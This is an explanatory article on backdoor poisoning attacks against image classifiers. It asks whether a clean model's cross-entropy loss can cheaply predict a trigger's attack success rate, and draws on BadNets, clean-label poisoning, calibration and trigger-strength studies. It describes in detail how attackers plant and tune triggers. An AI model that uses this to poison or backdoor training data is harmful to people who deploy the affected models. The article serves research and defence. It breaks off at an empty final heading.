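# Using a Clean Classifier's Loss to Predict How Well a Backdoor Trigger Works

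## What is a backdoor trigger, and what makes one effective?

A backdoor trigger is a change to an input, such as an added pattern, that makes a tampered machine-learning model give the answer an attacker wants. The attacker plants the backdoor beforehand, usually by slipping altered examples into someone else's training data. The model still works normally on ordinary inputs, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where the trigger may be a small square of pixels, a faint pattern across the whole picture, or a slight warping of it. The answer the attacker wants is one of the classifier's own categories, called the target label.

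Some triggers work much better than others. The direct way to find out how well one works is to put it into a dataset, train a model on that dataset and test the model, which takes a lot of compute. A test that takes less compute needs only a clean model, meaning a classifier whose training data nobody has tampered with. The tester adds the trigger to some images, runs them through the clean model and measures the loss, a number for how poorly the model's predictions fit a given label. It isn't obvious that this loss should predict the result of the direct test, since the clean model's training didn't involve the trigger.

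### One attack from start to finish

A common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers normally train on 50,000 photographs and hold back 10,000 for testing.

Suppose an attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to label images as "bird" whenever they contain a trigger, a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white patch in one corner. The attacker picks 75 training photographs at random, adds the patch to each, and changes their labels to "bird", the target label. The victim then trains a classifier on the full training set in the usual way, which produces a backdoored model. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs looks fine, but it classifies a truck with the patch in the corner as "bird".

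Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, ran this experiment for different target labels and found that about 75 poisoned images were enough for a very successful attack. Those images show trucks, frogs, ships and so on, and nothing in their content suggests "bird", but they all contain the patch. The attack works because the model can fit all of them at once by treating the patch as the mark of a bird, instead of memorising each picture separately.

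The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, here 75 out of 50,000, or 0.15%. Papers do not all divide by the same total, so their published rates are not always directly comparable. Turner and colleagues usually divide by the 5,000 training images in the target class, which makes the rate for the same 75 images 1.5%.

The corner patch goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, the paper that introduced backdoor attacks. In its scenario, a user without the computing power to train a network outsources the training to a contractor, who returns a network with a backdoor in it. The researchers tested a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner of images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage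 points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits failed to get the attacker's chosen label. For road signs, they used a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and the network classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office with a Post-it note on it.

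Gu and colleagues controlled the training and adjusted its settings in some of the digit runs, so their results did not settle how well a patch works when the attacker can change only the training data. The 2019 CIFAR-10 experiment largely settled that question. However, when Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran twelve attacks against sixteen defences in *BackdoorBench*, most of the defences removed the BadNets patch without much trouble. Researchers now use the patch mainly as a baseline.

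### Dirty labels, clean labels and surrogate models

The example is dirty-label poisoning because its 75 photographs carry wrong labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct, so the patch would go only onto photographs of real birds. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024) applies the same distinction to speech-understanding models and gives the usual reason for preferring clean labels, that a person checking the data has more trouble spotting the poisoned examples.

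Wrong labels make poisoned images easier to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images, then used it to score a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which had the patch and a false label. About 20 of the 300 images whose labels fitted worst were poisoned.

Backdoor attacks are much less effective when the attacker keeps the labels correct. When the same researchers put the patch only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack failed. Even with the patch on 1,250 of the 5,000 images in that class, only one of the ten classes passed 50% success. A photograph of a bird already contains what the model needs to answer "bird", so the model can learn the class without relying on the patch. The researchers then distorted the images slightly before adding the patch, which made the birds harder to recognise and the patch a more reliable guide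 to the label. With 75 such images, half the classes passed 50%. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) still describes clean-label attacks as weaker than those that change labels, because they need a higher poisoning rate and succeed less often.

The same patch on the same number of images can succeed or fail depending on which images carry it and how the attacker labels them. A low-compute test that measures only the trigger cannot distinguish these cases.

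Turner and colleagues needed a classifier to compute the distortions. Because the attacker in their scenario has no access to the victim's training process, they used a separately trained classifier, called a surrogate model. In one trial, they deliberately used a surrogate with a different architecture, trained on images from another dataset with the same ten classes. The attack was weaker but still clearly beat the plain clean-label patch. The clean-model test similarly relies on a surrogate, since the tester uses the loss of a classifier they have to predict how well the trigger will work on one they have not trained.

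### Four meanings of a good trigger

People who call a trigger "good" may have any of four properties in mind, and a trigger can have one without another.

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. Turner and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}} \,\right]$$

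where *x* is a test image, *y* its real label, *T(x)* the same image with the trigger and *f* the trained model. The condition after the bar leaves out the real birds, which a working classifier should call birds with or without a patch. CIFAR-10's test set has 9,000 photographs of other things. If the model answers "bird" on 8,100 of them once they carry the patch, the ASR is 90%.

A trigger is more learnable if it takes fewer poisoned examples or training steps for a model to link it to the target label. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Backdoor Learning Curves* by gradually raising the weight of the poisoned examples in training from zero to full and plotting the model's loss on triggered test images. An earlier drop in the loss means the model learns the backdoor more readily. The loss dropped faster with larger or more visible triggers, more poisoned examples and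 more flexible models.

Triggers that models learn quickly are often the ones that succeed, but the BadNets patch is an exception. Wu and colleagues found that training loss usually falls faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. With this patch it fell more slowly, yet the finished model still had a high ASR. They suspect the cause is data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that many training procedures apply to images, which a very small patch does not withstand well. The earlier clean-label experiments offer some support for this, since augmentation made a patch in one corner essentially useless and placing a copy in all four corners restored the attack.

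A third property of an effective trigger is that the backdoored model stays accurate on clean inputs, because a model that misclassifies ordinary photographs would soon be taken out of use. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) measured the drop in clean accuracy on three datasets and four network architectures. The drop was nearly always below one percentage point and about two at most, and it tended to grow with the poisoning rate.

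Finally, a trigger may be good because it is hard to notice. Wu and colleagues measure this with image-quality scores, some of which compare the altered picture with the original. But less noticeable triggers tend to be harder to learn. When Turner and colleagues made their patch fainter, the attack no longer worked with 75 clean-label images, but it did with 300.

A clean model's loss may predict attack success and learnability, the two properties considered from here on. It has little to do with clean accuracy, which is measured on images without the trigger, and it is at best an indirect guide to what a human inspector would notice.

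### Why a cheap predictor would be useful

Testing each candidate trigger takes at least one training run, and in practice several. Abad and colleagues studied how the size, position and colour of a plain square patch affect its success, and included two less visible kinds of trigger for comparison. They used four poisoning rates between 0.5% and 2% and repeated every setting five times, because random starting weights and randomness in training both affect the result. In total, they trained 11,120 backdoored models.

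Even then, the results followed no simple rule. With a black patch in the bottom-right corner and 1% poisoning, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width and height raised the attack's success rate on one network, a ResNet, from 40% to more than 90%. On CIFAR-10, a small black patch succeeded about 10% of the time against GoogLeNet and a white one of the same size almost 90%, though the two patches were also in different corners. Small patches worked better in the corners than in the middle on CIFAR-10, but the reverse was true on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. All of these networks were pretrained, and only some of their layers were retrained. The researchers concluded that backdoors are easier to implant when more of the network is trainable, so the exact figures may not carry over to training from scratch.

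The effect of architecture on a trigger's success also depends on the poisoning rate. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50 on data containing a pattern trigger. At a poisoning rate of 5%, after ten passes through the data, the trigger succeeded on 42% of test images with ResNet18 and 72% with ResNet50. At 15%, the figures were 88% and 94%, so testing only at the higher rate would suggest that the choice of network makes little difference.

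Repeating an identical attack can also give quite different results. Wu and colleagues observed this and attribute it to differences in which images receive the trigger. When they compared ways of choosing those images, the choice mattered at a 1% poisoning rate but made little difference at 10%. One training run per trigger is therefore not enough to rank two triggers of similar strength, especially at the low poisoning rates a careful attacker would prefer.

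All this makes a shortcut attractive, but a given clean model yields only one average loss for each trigger and label. The trigger's success rate varies with the victim's architecture, the poisoning rate and chance, so a single loss value cannot match every success rate. The loss might still rank triggers roughly correctly when everything else stays fixed, which would be enough to choose which ones to test with a full training run.

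### Cross-entropy

The loss in question is cross-entropy. For each image a classifier produces a list of probabilities, one per class, which add up to one. The cross-entropy for a label *y* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label:

$$\ell(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over CIFAR-10's ten classes has a loss of 2.3 whatever the label. The loss has no upper limit, so a few images on which the model is confidently wrong can greatly raise the average over many images.

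Cross-entropy also measures changes that don't show up in a count of right and wrong answers. For example, a clean model might give "bird" a probability of 1% on a photograph of a truck, and 20% once the patch is in the corner. If "truck" still has the highest probability, the model's answer has not changed, but the cross-entropy for "bird" has fallen from 4.6 to 1.6.

Training typically works by lowering this same loss, averaged over all the training examples. In a poisoned dataset, the average includes the images with the trigger, each scored against whatever label the attacker left on it. A tester with a clean model has to choose which label to use. The loss on a truck image with the trigger can be computed for "truck" or for "bird", and the two losses can change quite differently.

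## What exactly does the clean model's loss measure?

The target-label loss is a clean model's average cross-entropy on *n* photographs with the trigger when the tester scores every one against the attacker's label, such as "bird":

$$L_{\text{target}}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{t}\big(T(x_i)\big)$$

The true-label loss comes from the same photographs and the same predictions, but the tester scores each photograph against what it really shows:

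$$L_{\text{true}}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}\big(T(x_i)\big)$$

The notation is the same as before, with *xᵢ* for the *i*-th photograph, *yᵢ* for its real label and *t* for the target label.

Each loss is lower when the model gives the corresponding label a higher probability. A low target-label loss means the clean model already gives "bird" a high probability on trucks that carry the trigger, while a low true-label loss means it still recognises them as trucks. Calling a trigger "high-loss" without naming the label is therefore ambiguous.

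Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a loss of 0.51 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.60.

The two losses also cannot both be low. On a photograph of a truck, the probabilities of "truck" and "bird" add up to at most 100%, so at most one of the two labels can have a loss below 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. Both losses can be high, for instance if the trigger makes the model predict "ship".

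### Which photographs to average over

The attack success rate leaves out photographs that already belong to the target class, and the target-label loss should normally leave them out too. Suppose a trigger has almost no effect on a clean CIFAR-10 model, so that the loss for "bird" is 4.61 on photographs of other things and 0.05 on real birds. Averaging over the whole test set, of which a tenth is birds, gives 4.15. With the same losses in a dataset of two equally large classes, the average would be 2.33, and the trigger would seem to push images towards the target label even though it has almost no effect.

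In clean-label poisoning, however, the trigger goes only onto training photographs from the target class, and some researchers work with the loss on those. Every real label is then the target label, so the two losses become the same number, averaged over the *m* photographs in that class:

$$L_{\text{target}}(T) = L_{\text{true}}(T) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,y_i=t}\log p_{t}\big(T(x_i)\big)$$

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, designed a trigger to make this loss as low as possible on a surrogate model. They reasoned that a pattern that makes birds more recognisable as birds should also push other images towards "bird". Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, score the same kind of photograph against the same label but want the loss to be high. They prove an upper bound on how often a model trained on the poisoned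 data fails to give triggered images the target label. For the bound to be tight, a clean network must give real birds with the trigger a low probability of being birds. If that probability averages 5% or less, the loss is at least 3.0.

The loss on real birds also can't fall much. If a clean model gives a bird photograph a 95% probability of "bird", the loss is 0.05, and no trigger can lower it by more than that. On trucks, the loss for "bird" starts high and can fall a long way, so photographs from other classes are much better for distinguishing a trigger that pushes images towards "bird" from one that has no effect. Zeng and colleagues measured their attack's success on those other classes, so the loss they minimised and the success rate they report come from different images.

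The loss also depends on the trigger's strength. In the same experiments, the trigger could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 in the poisoned images and by up to 48 in the test images. The same pattern therefore has two losses, and a tester who wants to predict the success rate needs to know which strength was used to measure the loss.

### Three triggers in two different orders

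Suppose a tester tries three triggers on photographs of trucks, with "bird" as the target label. The first is a feathery texture over the whole picture, the second is a small patch in the corner, and the third is heavy stripes. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the clean model gives the same probabilities on every photograph for each trigger.

| Trigger | Probability of "bird" | Target-label loss | Probability of "truck" | True-label loss |
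|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Patch | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stripes | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

Of the three triggers, the texture has the lowest target-label loss, while the patch has the lowest true-label loss. The stripes have the highest loss on both measures.

The choice of loss affects which trigger a tester would pick. The texture has the lowest target-label loss, so it would suit a tester who wants a trigger that already pushes trucks towards "bird". A tester who wants to make trucks hard to recognise would look for a high true-label loss and pick the stripes, even though they have the highest target-label loss of the three. Both losses are high for the stripes because the clean model gives about 80% of the probability to the eight classes other than truck and bird.

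The patch has a high target-label loss because it leaves the model's predictions almost unchanged. The stripes have an even higher loss, probably because they move the image away from "bird". Neither loss alone is enough to tell whether a trigger has no effect or makes the target label less likely, because that depends on what the model predicted before the trigger was added.

### When the average loss and the success rate disagree

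The clean-model success rate is the attack success rate on a clean model, or how often the trigger works without any poisoning. It depends only on the model's top answer, so it can lead to a very different conclusion than the average loss.

Suppose a trigger is added to ten photographs, and the clean model gives the target label a probability of 0.9 on nine of them and 0.000001 on the tenth. The trigger succeeds nine times out of ten. Its loss is 0.11 on each of the nine and 13.8 on the tenth, for an average of 1.48. A second trigger never succeeds, because on all ten photographs the target label gets a probability of 0.3 and another class gets 0.6, but its average loss is lower, at 1.20.

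One photograph accounts for more than 90% of the first trigger's loss. Using the median would avoid the problem here, since it is 0.11 for the first trigger and 1.20 for the second. Limiting how much any one image can add would also work. If the tester treats every probability below 0.01 as 0.01, the first trigger's average falls to 0.56. Either change makes the result less sensitive to a few extreme images, but also hides some of the differences between very small probabilities.

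For a single photograph, the loss sometimes determines whether the clean model predicts the target label. If the loss is below 0.69, the target label has more than half the probability, so the model must predict it. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 means that the target label has less than a tenth of the probability, so another class must have a higher probability. Between these values, success depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. A very low average loss guarantees much more about the success rate than a high one does. Every failure adds at least 0.69 to the total, so an average of 0.07 guarantees that the trigger succeeds on the clean model roughly 90% of the time or more.

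Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out how this happens in a simple case. There are two classes, and the model gives its answer the same probability *c* every time. If it is right on a share *a* of the examples, the average loss is

$$L = -a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

The formula compares models, but it works equally well for comparing two triggers on one model if *a* is the share of images that receive the target label. A trigger that succeeds on 90% of images has a loss of 0.69 if the model is always 99.9% confident in its prediction. One that succeeds on 80% has a loss of 0.50 if the model is always 80% confident. The better trigger has the higher loss because the model is so confident when the trigger fails.

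The researchers also checked how often loss and accuracy disagree in practice. They trained a small network similar to a language model to tell whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, lower loss nearly always went with higher accuracy (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, when the longest in training had 16, the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. Images with a trigger also differ from the training data, but usually much less than these longer strings do, so the result is a reason for caution about the loss, not an estimate of how often it misleads.

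Something similar happens with ordinary photographs. In *Learning from few examples*, a 2022 paper on classifying retinal images, validation loss rose for most of training while accuracy kept improving. The paper attributes this to a small number of confident mistakes.

Still, the success rate cannot replace the loss. The patch and the stripes from the table both have a clean-model success rate of zero, as would most triggers that a clean model ignores. Only the loss distinguishes the two. Yu and colleagues' bound also uses the trained model's cross-entropy on the poisoned data instead of its error rate. They attribute this partly to the method of proof, but they also argue that the model has to learn the poisoned examples very well, not merely classify them correctly.

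### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. An overconfident model's accuracy is lower than its confidence, and an underconfident model's is higher. Two clean models can give the same answers but differ in calibration, in which case a trigger will have a different loss on each.

The clearest demonstration is temperature scaling, a common way to correct calibration after training. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class. Temperature scaling divides all these scores, *z*, by a constant *τ* before turning them into probabilities:

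$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(z/\tau)$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Temperature doesn't change which class has the highest score, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, so the clean-model success rate stays the same.

Changing the temperature can change the loss a great deal, even though the patch and the model's predicted class stay the same. In the corner patch example, the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.95 and "bird" 0.01. Suppose the other eight classes share the remaining 4% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 then lowers the target-label loss from 4.61 to 2.80 and raises the true-label loss from 0.05 to 0.52.

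Changing the temperature can even reverse which of two triggers has the lower loss. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a truck image with the first trigger gets 10% for "bird" and 90% for "truck". With the second trigger, it gets 12% for "bird" and equal shares of the rest for the other nine classes, so "bird" narrowly wins. The target-label losses are 2.30 and 2.12, so the successful trigger has the lower loss. At a temperature of 2, the losses become 1.39 and 2.21, so the failed trigger has the lower loss. A ranking that holds at several temperatures is more reliable than one that appears at a single temperature.

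Training choices have similar effects. Label smoothing gives every class a little probability in the training labels to keep the model from becoming too confident. With ten classes, the setting Roschewitz and colleagues use gives the correct label 95.5% and every other label 0.5%. A model that fitted those labels perfectly would have a target-label loss of 5.30 on any truck photograph without a trigger. A model trained without smoothing might give the target label, "bird", a far smaller probability on the same photograph, which would make the loss far higher.

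The usual calibration tests also reveal little about the accuracy of the target label's probability, which matters most here. Expected calibration error, the most common measure, compares accuracy with the model's confidence in its top answer. When a clean model ignores the trigger, the target label is one of the unlikely classes. A model can have well-calibrated confidence in "truck" and still assign "bird" 0.1% when it should be 1%, which changes the target-label loss by 2.3.

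### Architecture and altered images

Correcting a model's calibration on ordinary photographs does not guarantee good calibration on altered ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and on versions of it with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. As the corruption got worse, the three older designs, ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer, became more overconfident. The three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, started out underconfident. Corruption also raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, but this offset some of their underconfidence, so their calibration improved.

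Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 on the original images, but it made EVA's calibration worse on the two most severe levels of corruption. A temperature chosen on clean images may therefore be wrong for triggered images, especially if the trigger changes the image a lot. A small patch probably causes less trouble than heavy noise, but these experiments did not include triggers.

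Temperature scaling can change cross-entropy by a large amount. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports its effect on several models of satellite and other geographical imagery. On the most severely corrupted images, it lowered the loss of one model, Prithvi, by 4.9 and raised that of another, Panopticon, by 0.9. The target-label losses of the patch and the stripes in the earlier example differ by only 2.3. Comparing absolute losses across architectures is therefore unreliable, and it makes more sense to compare triggers on the same clean model.

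Architecture can also change how a trigger affects the model's answers. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used surrogate models to compute faint patterns that lower the loss for a chosen label, then tested the patterns on a clean PreResNet18. The patterns succeeded 76% of the time when the surrogate was also a PreResNet18, 61% when it was a ResNet18, 44% when it was a MobileNet-V2 and 41% when it was an EfficientNet-B0.

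A loss from the model that helped design the trigger will therefore tend to overstate how well the trigger works. In another comparison, Huang and colleagues trained two clean networks of the same type from different random starting weights, then made the triggers with one and tested them on the other. This removes the most obvious source of bias, but it doesn't show how well the trigger would work on a different architecture.

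### Averaging over several clean models

Using several clean models makes the result less dependent on the quirks of any one. The tester can average the models' losses, or average their probabilities and then compute the loss, and these two methods can give very different numbers. Suppose one model gives "bird" a probability of 0.60 on a truck image with the trigger applied, and another gives it 0.001. Averaging the losses gives 3.71, while averaging the probabilities first gives a loss of 1.20.

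The average of the models' losses stays high if even one model assigns the target label almost no probability. This is useful when the victim's architecture is unknown and the trigger has to work on whatever model the victim trains. Averaging the probabilities before computing the loss treats the models as a single ensemble and can hide one model's low probability. Listing each model's loss separately keeps that visible and shows whether the models rank the triggers in the same order.

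Ensembles are better calibrated than single models. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image-classification tasks and tested them under realistic changes, such as a different medical scanner or photographs from another region. Combining models improved calibration on both the original and the changed images. On the changed images, it worked best when the researchers corrected each model before combining them.

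However, every trigger needs to be tested on the same number of models. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) gives an example with photographs of skin lesions. Its ensemble consisted of repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off. As the number of runs grew, the cross-entropy fell steadily, even on images that the full ensemble got wrong, while accuracy showed no clear trend. A trigger tested on ten combined models could therefore have a lower loss than one tested on two simply because there were more models.

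### Subtracting the loss without the trigger

A clean model may give the target label a fair amount of probability before anyone adds a trigger. Cats often look somewhat like dogs, for example, while trucks do not. To isolate the trigger's own effect, the tester can subtract the loss on the same photographs without it:

$$\Delta_{\text{target}}(T)=L_{\text{target}}(T)-L_{\text{target}}(\text{no trigger})$$

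The value is negative when the trigger moves images towards the target label and positive when it moves them away. Huang and colleagues name triggers with the opposite sign, so a positive trigger lowers the loss and a negative trigger raises it. A neutral trigger has a value near zero. The same subtraction for the true label gives a positive value when the trigger makes images harder to recognise.

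The change in loss corresponds to the factor by which the trigger multiplies the target label's probability. For example, raising the probability of "bird" from 1% to 20%, a factor of 20, lowers the target-label loss by 3.0. The average change over many photographs gives the typical factor.

Subtracting the loss without a trigger doesn't change how triggers rank when the tester compares them on the same photographs with the same clean model and target label, because that loss is the same for all of them. Subtraction becomes useful when the photographs, model or label differ. For example, if the target label is "dog", a trigger might raise its probability from 5% to 50% on photographs of cats and from 0.01% to 0.1% on photographs of trucks. The final losses are 0.69 and 6.91, but the change is −2.3 in both cases because the trigger multiplied both probabilities by ten.

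But the trigger may already make the clean model classify the cats as dogs, whereas it is far from doing so with the trucks. A tester comparing different classes therefore needs both the change in loss, which measures how far the trigger moves the image, and the loss itself, which shows where the image ends up. Subtracting the loss without the trigger doesn't correct for calibration either, because changing the temperature alters the two losses by different amounts.

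*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses a fall in loss to compare triggers, but measures it over the first rounds of training on poisoned data. The clean-model version compares the loss on the same photographs with and without the trigger, and needs no training on poisoned data.

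## Why might the loss predict how well a backdoor is learned?

A trigger might work better when the clean model's loss on the target label is low, because the model already connects the trigger with that label and training has little left to add. But the opposite is also plausible. When the loss is high, each poisoned example produces a large error during training, and large errors change a network's weights more.

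### Features the model already has

Most layers of an image classifier turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, which respond to things like edges, textures and shapes. For each class, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. In the earlier example, the feathery texture has a target-label loss of only 0.51 because it activates features that already count towards "bird". To make the backdoor reliable, training only has to strengthen those features' weights. With the corner patch, training first has to make some features respond to the patch, and then make the last layer count them towards "bird".

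The loss roughly indicates how much the model's output has to change. If the scores of the other classes stay fixed, the score for "bird" has to rise by 4.6 with the patch and by 6.9 with the stripes for its probability to reach 50%. These increases are almost equal to the two losses. With the texture, the probability is already above 50%.

This argument depends on the victim's network learning much the same features as the clean model. That seems only partly true, since Huang and colleagues' patterns worked far less often on a different architecture.

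### Larger errors produce larger gradients

Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight does. The case for a high loss starts with the gradient for the target label's score. Written in terms of the classifier's raw scores *z*, the cross-entropy for the target label *t* is

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = -z_t + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

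Differentiating with respect to the target's score, and to the score of any other class *j*, gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_t} = -(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j$$

The gradient for the target label's score therefore has size one minus that label's probability. This is 0.40 for the texture, where "bird" has a probability of 0.60, and 0.99 for the patch, where the probability is 0.01. Each poisoned photograph with the patch pushes the "bird" score up about two and a half times as hard as one with the texture.

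But the gradient can't exceed 1, however high the loss, and it has already reached 0.95 at a loss of 3. The stripes' loss is 2.3 higher than the patch's, yet their gradient for "bird" is less than 1% larger.

Training also pushes down the scores of the other classes. The table gives the gradients for the three triggers, assuming the remaining probability is shared equally among the other eight classes. The last column gives the overall length of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all ten values.

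| Trigger | Target-label loss | Gradient for "bird" | Gradient for "truck" | Length of the whole gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Patch | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| Stripes | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.20 | 1.06 |

The stripes have the highest loss, but the patch has the largest overall gradient because the clean model gives "truck" such a high probability. Even if large gradients made a good trigger, the target-label loss would not always rank triggers by gradient size.

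A larger gradient also doesn't mean that the model reaches the target label sooner. In a two-class model where training raises the gap between the target's score and the other class's score at a rate of one minus the target's probability, reaching 90% takes 9.3 units of time from a start of 60%, and 15.8 units from a start of 1%. The gap grows faster at first for the trigger that starts at 1%, which has the higher loss, but that trigger always reaches 90% later because it has to pass through 60% on the way.

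The large gradient changes how much the network learns from the poisoned examples. With the texture, the errors soon become small, so training barely changes the weights, whereas with the patch, the errors stay large until the network responds to the patch itself. Yu and colleagues prefer a high loss in clean-label poisoning for the same reason.

Some of this learning may not go into the trigger. The gradient for a weight in the last layer is the gradient for the score multiplied by the value of that weight's feature. Features that respond to trucks are also active in the poisoned photographs, so those photographs pull the features' weights towards "bird", while thousands of clean truck photographs pull them back towards "truck". Only the weights for features that respond to the trigger get a consistent pull. A patch may have no effect on a clean model's output because no feature responds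 to it, or because features respond but the last layer gives them no weight. The loss is the same in both cases, but the model should learn the backdoor much more easily in the second.

The clean model's gradients also suit a victim who fine-tunes a clean model on poisoned data, but may not suit one who trains from scratch, starting with random weights. If these weights give each of the ten classes a probability of about 10%, the gradient for "bird" is about 0.90 whatever the trigger. Differences between triggers appear only later, and by then the network may have learned the trigger alongside the ordinary classes, without ever passing through the state that the clean model represents.

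Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured gradients during training on poisoned data. They put the BadNets patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and recorded the loss on clean and triggered test images after each pass through the data. In the first five passes, the triggered images had larger gradients and their loss fell faster than that of clean images. This fits the idea that large gradients go with fast learning, but the experiment didn't compare different triggers. Wu and colleagues, using the same kind of patch, found that training loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, so the result probably depends on the training procedure.

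### A stronger training trigger can weaken the backdoor

The gradient argument would favour triggers that leave the classifier with a lot to learn. A mathematical model of poisoning shows one way this can be right, although it uses the errors of the classifier being trained rather than those of a clean classifier.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies data in which each of two classes forms a Gaussian cloud, a bell-shaped spread of points around an average. The clouds have the same shape, and their averages lie on opposite sides of zero. The attacker takes some examples from one class, shifts them by a distance *α* in a fixed direction *v*, and relabels them as the other class. The shift is the trigger, and *α* is its strength in training. The trigger's strength at test time is fixed, as the size of a sticker on a stop sign would be, so the attacker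 can choose only its strength in training.

The victim trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each input dimension by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is positive or negative. A penalty keeps the weights from growing too large. The backdoor's effect depends mainly on the trigger alignment, the amount by which one unit of the trigger raises the score for the target class. When the classifier minimises the squared loss, and the data have many dimensions and a comparable number of examples, the alignment is approximately

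$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

*A*, *B* and *C* depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the penalty, but not on the trigger's strength. The alignment rises at first, peaks at

$$\alpha^\star=\sqrt{B/C}$$

and then falls. *A* affects only the height of the curve, so it can be set to 1 for illustration. With *B* = 1 and *C* = 4, the peak is at a strength of 0.5, where the alignment is 0.25. At a strength of 2 it has dropped to about 0.12.

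The decline happens because a model can learn a strong trigger with only a small weight. Suppose the trigger has to add 1 to the score for the model to fit the poisoned examples. This takes a weight of 1 at a training strength of 1, but only 0.1 at a strength of 10. If the attacker then uses a strength of 0.5 at test time, the trigger adds 0.5 to the score in the first case and only 0.05 in the second.

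Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak also occurs with logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. Here it occurs because the gradient shrinks. Once the trigger is very strong, the model fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly, so they produce hardly any error and barely change the weights further.

The best strength also depends on the poisoning rate. *C* grows with the share of poisoned examples, so with more poisoning, alignment peaks at a lower strength. Extra poisoned examples raise the alignment when the trigger is weak but lower it when the trigger is very strong. A clean model's loss can't reflect these effects.

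To see whether the result extends beyond linear classifiers, Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and cars. They used a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner as the trigger, poisoned 5% of the data and averaged the results over 25 runs. With the trigger's strength at test time fixed at 0.5, the attack success rate again rose and then fell as the training trigger got stronger, while accuracy on clean images rose. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to linear models, but they tested only one small patch on an easy two-class task.

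An earlier analysis by Wang, Kundu and colleagues, *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), seems to contradict it. They conclude that larger triggers make more successful attacks. When they put a square patch on CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet, 87% of triggered images got the target label at a pixel value of 15 out of 255, and 99% at a value of 30.

The difference is that their trigger is equally strong in training and at test time. The formula from the 2026 paper gives the same answer in that situation. The trigger then adds its strength times the alignment to the score, which is

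$$\alpha\,h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha^2}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

and this rises steadily. With the same values as before, it goes from 0.125 at a strength of 0.5 to 0.235 at a strength of 2. So "stronger is better" holds when the attacker can use the strong trigger on the finished model, and fails when only the training images can carry it.

### Directions in which clean images hardly vary

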